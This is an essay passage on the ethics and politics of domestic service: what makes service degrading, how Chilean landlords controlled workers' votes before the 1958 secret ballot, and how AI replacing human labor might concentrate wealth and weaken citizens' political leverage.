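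Conditions can make a large difference to people doing the same chores. A reader of Segal's essay compared their two grandmothers, both Black women who did domestic work in the American South. One worked for a rich white family in Alabama under segregation and spent most of her waking hours on their needs, which strained her marriage and kept her from her own children. The other kept house for Catholic priests from nine to five and was home in time to cook dinner for her family. She regarded the work as honest and dignified. The reader called the first a servant and the second an employee. This is one family's memory, but both women cooked and cleaned, so the difference came from their hours and alternatives.

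Some employers want deference as well as clean rooms, however. The sociologist Judith Rollins, whom Segal quotes, reported that all the American domestic workers in her study agreed that employers liked some deference and "outward signs of subservience". American history also suggests that deference is separate from the housework itself. *Suited for Service* describes how the informal "help" of the early 1800s gave way to the "domestic servant", a more formal role that came to require workers whom employers considered racially inferior.

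People with good alternatives sometimes choose to serve. A butler writing in the New Statesman (2012) had turned down a training contract at a law firm, and described the work as "altruism at its best". For *The Dialogical Servant* (2020), Sally Eales interviewed servants in elite British homes and read servants' letters from the 19th century. She argues against reducing servants' lives to stereotypes. People who stay in such jobs and agree to talk about them are probably happier than those who left.

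It is uncertain whether servants today are less satisfied than other low-paid workers. Satisfaction is a weak test of dignity anyway; Jacobs's survey showed that people can be satisfied with a job and still want to leave it. The jobs people refuse are better evidence, but most of the posts that young women refused in Maine and Ontario were live-in, so the women may have disliked the long hours and loneliness as much as the serving.

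### Serving someone and being at their mercy

Anderson thinks equality is mainly about how people relate to one another, and only secondarily about how much each person has. In her view, equals "do not live at the mercy of others' wills". Everyone in a modern economy depends on other people's work, so cooking someone's dinner does not make the cook inferior. She becomes subordinate if the person she cooks for can also decide where she sleeps, whom she sees and whether she may stay in the country.

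Kindness does not remove this kind of power. In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) notes that the Romans considered a slave unfree however much latitude the master allowed, because the master could always withdraw it. A maid in Riyadh whose sponsor never raises his voice is far better off than one whose sponsor shouts, but both depend on their sponsor's goodwill. A Belgian cleaner with eight customers does not depend much on any one of them.

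Libertarians would answer that the maid agreed to the contract and presumably preferred it to staying at home. Anderson replies that free choice among options doesn't justify the options themselves. She also thinks people can't sign away their basic freedoms, because other people's duty to respect those freedoms doesn't depend on consent. On her view, a society may not create jobs that amount to servitude, and it should pay full-time workers enough to live as equals if it can. Her view still allows many people to work as cleaners, cooks and nannies, as long as they can quit.

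A good public income would remove much of an employer's power by making it easy to leave, but it might not remove every objection to service. *The Pecking Order* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, 2024) explains Niko Kolodny's argument that people have a claim against being put below others in power, authority or regard. A footman with a comfortable public income can escape his employer's power and authority by resigning, but while he stands in the hall in livery, his job is to look like his employer's inferior. Anderson accepts large gaps in income more readily when money can't easily buy status, but status service is one of the most direct ways to buy it.

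### Hired for being human

Once machines can shine shoes, cook and open doors, anyone who employs a human servant is a little like Gorz's shoeshine customer. He no longer needs a person to do the chore, so he must want one for some other reason, which could be flattering or insulting to the servant.

Bryan Boyle, who trained and worked as a butler, describes in *Labour of Distinction* (2025) four ways butlers produce their employers' status. They manage the things that display class, such as private dinners. They do dirty and tedious work, which lets the employer seem at ease. They dress conspicuously as servants and exaggerate their skills. And they serve so discreetly that nobody treats them as taking part in the occasion.

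Machines could probably do the dirty work, and they wouldn't need training to go unnoticed. The conspicuous display would be the hardest part to automate, because it depends on guests seeing a person defer. Automation could therefore remove the most useful parts of a butler's job and leave the most submissive part.

Teaching and nursing differ from a footman's work because they don't require the worker to act as an inferior. A good teacher tells pupils when they are wrong, and a good nurse may insist that a patient get out of bed. Both have some authority over the people they serve. Elena Icardi notes in *Relations of Inferiority* that, for Kolodny, being under a teacher need not be objectionable, since he objects only to hierarchies that nothing tempers. A nurse may give better care by sitting down beside a patient and disagreeing with him, but a footman who did the same with guests would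 not be doing the job he is paid for.

So one can ask whether a service would lose its value if the worker behaved as the customer's equal. The answer depends on how people do the job, not on its title. A private nurse who must flatter a rich patient to keep her home is closer to the footman. A footman with other ways to earn a living might be closer to an actor who plays a servant on stage, although the audience can't learn from an actor's bow who really ranks above whom.

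Paid companions are a harder case because their employers want to feel that someone cares about them. For *Better than your mother* (2002), Rachel Sherman spent 12 months in two luxury hotels and found that much of what set their service apart was signs of care, such as anticipating guests' needs and seeming sincere. Gorz thought that affection becomes an imitation when people sell it, but that doctors and teachers could take money and still care, as long as the money let them practice their profession and was not their reason for practicing it.

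By that standard, a companion who would be destitute without the job is in a poor position to offer what her employer wants, because she has a strong reason to pretend she likes his company and he has no good way to tell whether she does. If she has enough to live on and stays anyway, he can be more confident that she likes it. A buyer of human-intrinsic service may therefore have a selfish reason to want servants who can afford to leave. This reason doesn't apply to status service, because a footman who is afraid of losing his job can impress guests just as well.

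## Political stability in a society of owners and servants

A servant who depends on one employer for a living may find it hard to oppose that employer in politics. The economist Adam Smith thought such dependence had once been the basis of lords' power. In a country with little trade and no fine manufactured goods, he wrote in 1776, a great landowner could do little with most of his income except feed other people. His retainers had nothing to give him in return, so they obeyed him for the same reason soldiers obey the prince who pays them. Smith gave the example of Cameron of Lochiel, a Scottish Highland chief whose rents never exceeded £500 a year but who took 800 of his own people into the rebellion of 1745.

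Trade gave the lords other things to buy. Smith wrote that they exchanged what could have fed a thousand men for a year, and with it their authority over those men, for a pair of diamond buckles. By his time, a man with £10,000 a year could command perhaps ten footmen. A rich man's spending still supported as many people as before, or more, but most were craftsmen and merchants with hundreds of other customers, so they did not have to obey him.

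If factories without workers made an owner's luxuries, buying them would support no craftsmen. The people who lived on his spending would again be mainly those who served him in person, and many would depend on a single household. But private armies would probably not return. The Highland chief Lochiel found his people useful because they could fight, and an owner with machines to guard him would not need servants for that. He would also have far more to buy than a medieval lord did, and so less reason to keep many retainers.

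### Landlords and votes in Chile

Chile provides unusually good evidence on whether employers can control their workers' votes. Before 1958, each Chilean party printed its own ballot papers and voters had to ask for the one they wanted, so others could easily find out how they voted. Many large estates employed *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived on the landlord's property. Only literate people could vote, so landlords taught the *inquilinos* to sign their names, registered them and went with them to the polls.

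Baland and Robinson (2006), in *Land and Power*, explain why landlords could get these votes cheaply. An inquilino's life was hard but better than a migrant laborer's, so he had a lot to lose if the landlord expelled him. Landlords already offered terms good enough to make workers fear dismissal, because that fear made them work harder. They could use the same threat to control votes at little extra cost. A party would have had to pay full price for an independent farmer's vote.

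In May 1958 Chile introduced a single official ballot paper, which made the vote secret. Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 of the country's 295 municipalities. If landlords had controlled votes, the right-wing parties they supported should have done best in places with many inquilinos before the reform and lost the most support there afterward.

The right's share of the vote fell by 16.2 percentage points in municipalities with fewer inquilinos than the median and by 30.3 points in those with more. In the province of Colchagua it fell from 70.2% to 22.5%. In 1957, the right's vote share was about six points higher in municipalities where inquilinos' share of the electorate was 14 points higher, but by 1965 this difference had disappeared. The share of land in large farms had no clear effect once Baland and Robinson accounted for inquilinos, so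 workers' dependence seems to have mattered more than the size of estates.

The secret ballot may not explain the whole change. The Christian Democrats, a party founded in 1957, appealed to rural voters and might have taken votes from the right anyway. The effect was also smaller and less certain in 1961, the first parliamentary election after the reform, though voters and parties may have needed time to adjust. In *Land and Politics*, Bellemare describes a follow-up study in which land prices fell about 26% after the reform in areas where landlords and workers had strong ties. The fall suggests that buyers had been paying partly for control over votes, although fear of land reform could also have lowered prices.

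A secret ballot can therefore protect servants' votes even if they can't afford to lose their jobs, but it doesn't protect political activity that employers can see. Baland and Robinson point out that an employer can still dismiss workers for demonstrating or joining a union. Live-in servants would find both hard to hide.

### Live-in servants and the British vote

Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872, but most live-in servants could not vote until well into the 20th century. Most were women, who had no parliamentary vote before 1918. According to Surrey History Centre's *The parliamentary franchise before 1918*, an 1884 act gave the vote to men who lived in a dwelling that came with their job, but only if their master did not live there too. A gardener with a cottage on the estate could therefore qualify, but a footman who slept in his employer's attic could not.

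In the 1890s the Court of Appeal ruled that a policeman's cubicle in a barracks was not a separate dwelling. John Blundell Maple, an MP who employed many live-in workers, told the House of Commons in 1899 that rulings like this kept about 100,000 men from voting, including policemen, shop assistants and grooms (Hansard). His bill to give them the vote applied only where the employer lived elsewhere, so it would not have helped footmen who lived in their employer's house.

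Britain's 1918 reform gave the vote to all men aged 21 or over, but only to women aged 30 or over who met a property test or whose husbands did. This left out many live-in servants. According to Thane, in *Why did only some women get the vote in 1918*, politicians believed that older women were less likely to become socialists, and the property test added to this conservative bias. *The wrong kind of working class woman* (Cambridge University Press, 2019) notes that servants made up about a third of women in paid work but seldom appeared in suffrage propaganda, which focused on factory and sweatshop workers. Many servants were nevertheless active in local campaigns.

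Women in Britain got the vote on the same terms as men in 1928. In 1931, England and Wales had more servants than at any other census in Stigler's series. Political equality is therefore compatible with mass domestic service, at least for a while.

### What servants could threaten

Each extension of the vote gave poorer people more power to tax richer ones. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich nevertheless agreed in order to prevent revolution, and that they gave people votes instead of just money because promises of money were not believable.

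Suppose, for example, that people without property could win a revolt only about one year in ten, when war has weakened the army. In such a year, the owners promise everyone $10,000 a year. But the owners can stop paying once the army recovers, so people should expect the money only in years when the army is weak, an average of $1,000 a year. If a revolt would bring them $5,000 a year after counting the damage, they will revolt despite the promise. Giving people the vote is more convincing because they keep it after the army recovers and can use it to make sure the payments continue.

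The timing of some reforms fits this theory. Revolutions in France and parts of Germany in 1848 came shortly before democratic reforms in Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, as Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes. Rulers had other motives too. Before 1918, 40% of adult men in Britain had no vote, and Thane writes that the wartime government felt it had to reward the men it was conscripting. In both explanations, ordinary people had leverage over their rulers, who either feared a revolution or needed soldiers.

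Servants had less leverage than other workers. Miners could cut off the country's fuel, and soldiers could refuse to fight. British maids gained the vote partly because these groups had already won it. If machines dug the coal and fought the wars, no stronger group of workers would be left to win rights that servants could later share, and a strike by servants alone would not stop the machines.

Servants could still revolt. They would be numerous and would know their employers' houses and daily habits, but these advantages would make them more dangerous to individual families than to the government. Frightened owners might share more of their wealth, or they might replace their staff with machines.

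### Rulers who no longer need workers

Rudolf Laine makes a broader version of this argument in The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on how AI could change who has power. Laine writes that most people's power comes mainly from their ability to do useful work. He gives three reasons why states came to care more about their people over the past few centuries: moral ideas changed, countries became rich enough to help the poor, and states needed educated and productive citizens to compete with one another. AI would make countries richer still, but it would remove the need for productive citizens.

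Replacing labor with AI would concentrate income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that each person has only one brain but can own any number of machines. Laine doubts that governments would reverse this concentration, citing Walter Scheidel's history *The Great Leveler*, which attributes large falls in inequality only to total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. In one of Laine's worse scenarios, the people who own capital when AI replaces labor become a permanent aristocracy.

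*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains how governments could stop depending on their citizens. Governments now need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army and police. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, especially orders to attack people like their own families. If AI did this work, tax revenue would come mostly from machines, and a government could predict and suppress protests without human help. In the example above, there would be no more dangerous years, and owners would no longer have to promise anything.

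Paying taxes would not make servants important to the government again. Their wages would come from their employers' income from machines, so the government could collect the same money by taxing the owners directly.

Oil states are the usual comparison. Kulveit and colleagues claim that governments with resource income become less responsive to their citizens. The Gulf monarchies fit this claim, since Saudis, for example, cannot vote their rulers out. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI, makes a stronger claim, that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments do not depend on their work. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia, whose citizens mostly live fairly well and share in the oil income. The servants in Saudi homes are mostly foreigners, whom the government can deport, so a country whose servants were its own citizens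 would have to keep order in some other way.

A public income would help servants leave bad employers, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would make people dependent on the state instead. If officials could stop the payments of anyone who protested, the state would have the kind of power over citizens that Chilean landlords had over inquilinos. Payments that officials cannot withdraw, or shares in the machines themselves, would be safer, as long as courts still protected people's right to them.

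### Owners need the state, and voters may act in time

Owners would also depend on the state. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, notes that their wealth would be paper claims that have value only while the government enforces them. Governments now have good reason to respect property, because people work and invest less when they expect to lose what they earn. But machines would keep working whoever owned them, so a government at war could seize the factories without losing any production.

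This makes a permanent aristocracy less likely, but it would help servants only if the government answered to them. If a few generals ran the government, servants would just have different masters. Borretti is not optimistic either, and expects machines to eventually replace the people in government too.

The blogger Scott Alexander is more hopeful. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to an earlier version of Laine's essay, he argues that voters tolerate great fortunes partly because they think capitalism is necessary for growth, and that they might be less generous to idle plutocrats who stayed rich forever. He finds it "pretty likely" that governments will intervene and democratic rules will continue to apply.

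The taxes would not have to be enormous if they lasted. Suppose machines earn their owners 8% a year, a wealth tax takes five percentage points of that, and total wealth grows by 5% a year. An owner who reinvests everything left after the tax gets 3% richer each year, but his share of total wealth halves in about 36 years. Alexander concedes that campaigns for wealth taxes have mostly failed so far. He thinks it may be more important to ensure that the government is still democratic once AI has taken over most work, because voters could then pass the tax.

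*How to Count AIs* (2026) likewise expects that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. The disagreement is mostly about how much influence those votes would have. Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue while politicians rely on AI to advise them and to write laws that few citizens understand. Chile held regular elections before 1958, but on many estates the landlord decided how people voted. A fairly simple change in voting procedure that year gave rural workers real influence, so votes that seem worthless can become valuable again.

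Norway shows that a country can be rich in oil and democratic. Laine's best case is a richer and more unequal Norway, in which everyone lives well but hardly anyone can move up in society. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, which supports Alexander's advice to protect democracy early. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their government still needs them. Neither Norway nor the Gulf shows what happens to an established democracy once its people's work is no longer useful.

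According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of people gradually losing power also tend to assume that technology keeps advancing in the meantime, but angry voters could interrupt that progress.

### Professionals pushed into service

Victorian Britain was very unequal and had huge numbers of servants, but it went generations without a revolution. Most of its servants were young women from poor families who had never expected a profession, and many left service when they married. They were also scattered among households with only one or two other servants. A society that turned lawyers and programmers into attendants within a few years would be much less likely to remain stable, because these people would be aware of having lost their professions.

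No study has followed professionals into domestic service, but research on earlier automation gives some idea of how people react to losing status. Jacobs reviews studies in which workers who lost out turned to right-wing populist parties, many of which do not favor larger welfare payments, rather than to parties that promised them more support. Generous benefits did not seem to prevent this. A common explanation is that people also want respect and a secure place in society, which money does not replace. A former accountant who earned a good living as a butler might therefore still be angry.

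Jacobs's 2026 survey supports part of this explanation. About a quarter of the workers he classified valued their jobs mainly for pay and benefits. The rest cared most about purpose (33%), the company of other people (23%) or status (17%). Workers who cared mainly about money had the most negative view of AI's political effects and supported redistribution most. But workers with other motives showed the strongest link between expecting AI to damage jobs in their own industry and being pessimistic about politics or believing the system is "rigged". These are correlations, and people who already distrust politics may also expect the worst from AI.

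The survey suggests that some countries are closer to a backlash than others. In Britain, people with a negative view of AI's effect on jobs outnumbered those with a positive one by 36 percentage points, and only 14% expected its economic effects to benefit ordinary citizens. Danes were the least afraid of losing their own jobs to AI, and more of them expected it to be good for the economy than bad, by 24 points. One reason may be Denmark's generous support for people who lose their jobs. In the mostly graduate Indian sample, 27% named automation by AI as the greatest threat to their careers over the next decade.

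More than half of the workers who cared most about status said that if they no longer had their job but had a guaranteed income, they would start a business, look for other work or do something similar. They would have few ways to do so in an economy where machines ran the businesses. Some might accept service as teachers or nurses, who have authority of their own. Many would probably refuse to be footmen unless they had no other income. A government that left them without one would create a large group of educated people who had free time and a grievance.

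A return to service would be less politically dangerous if it took decades. Most British and Brazilian families left service when daughters took different jobs from their mothers, and families could return the same way, with young people entering service because the professions had stopped hiring. These young people would never have had a professional career to lose, so they might be less angry than someone dismissed from one at 45.

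Such a society could be stable and still unjust. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, fear of unrest was one of the main reasons elites shared power, so a government that could prevent all unrest might preserve an unfair system longer than any Victorian government could. Unrest would not necessarily help servants, though. Jacobs notes that loss of status can increase hostility to outsiders, and in many countries the servants are migrants. Former professionals who had to compete with them for work might turn against them rather than the owners.
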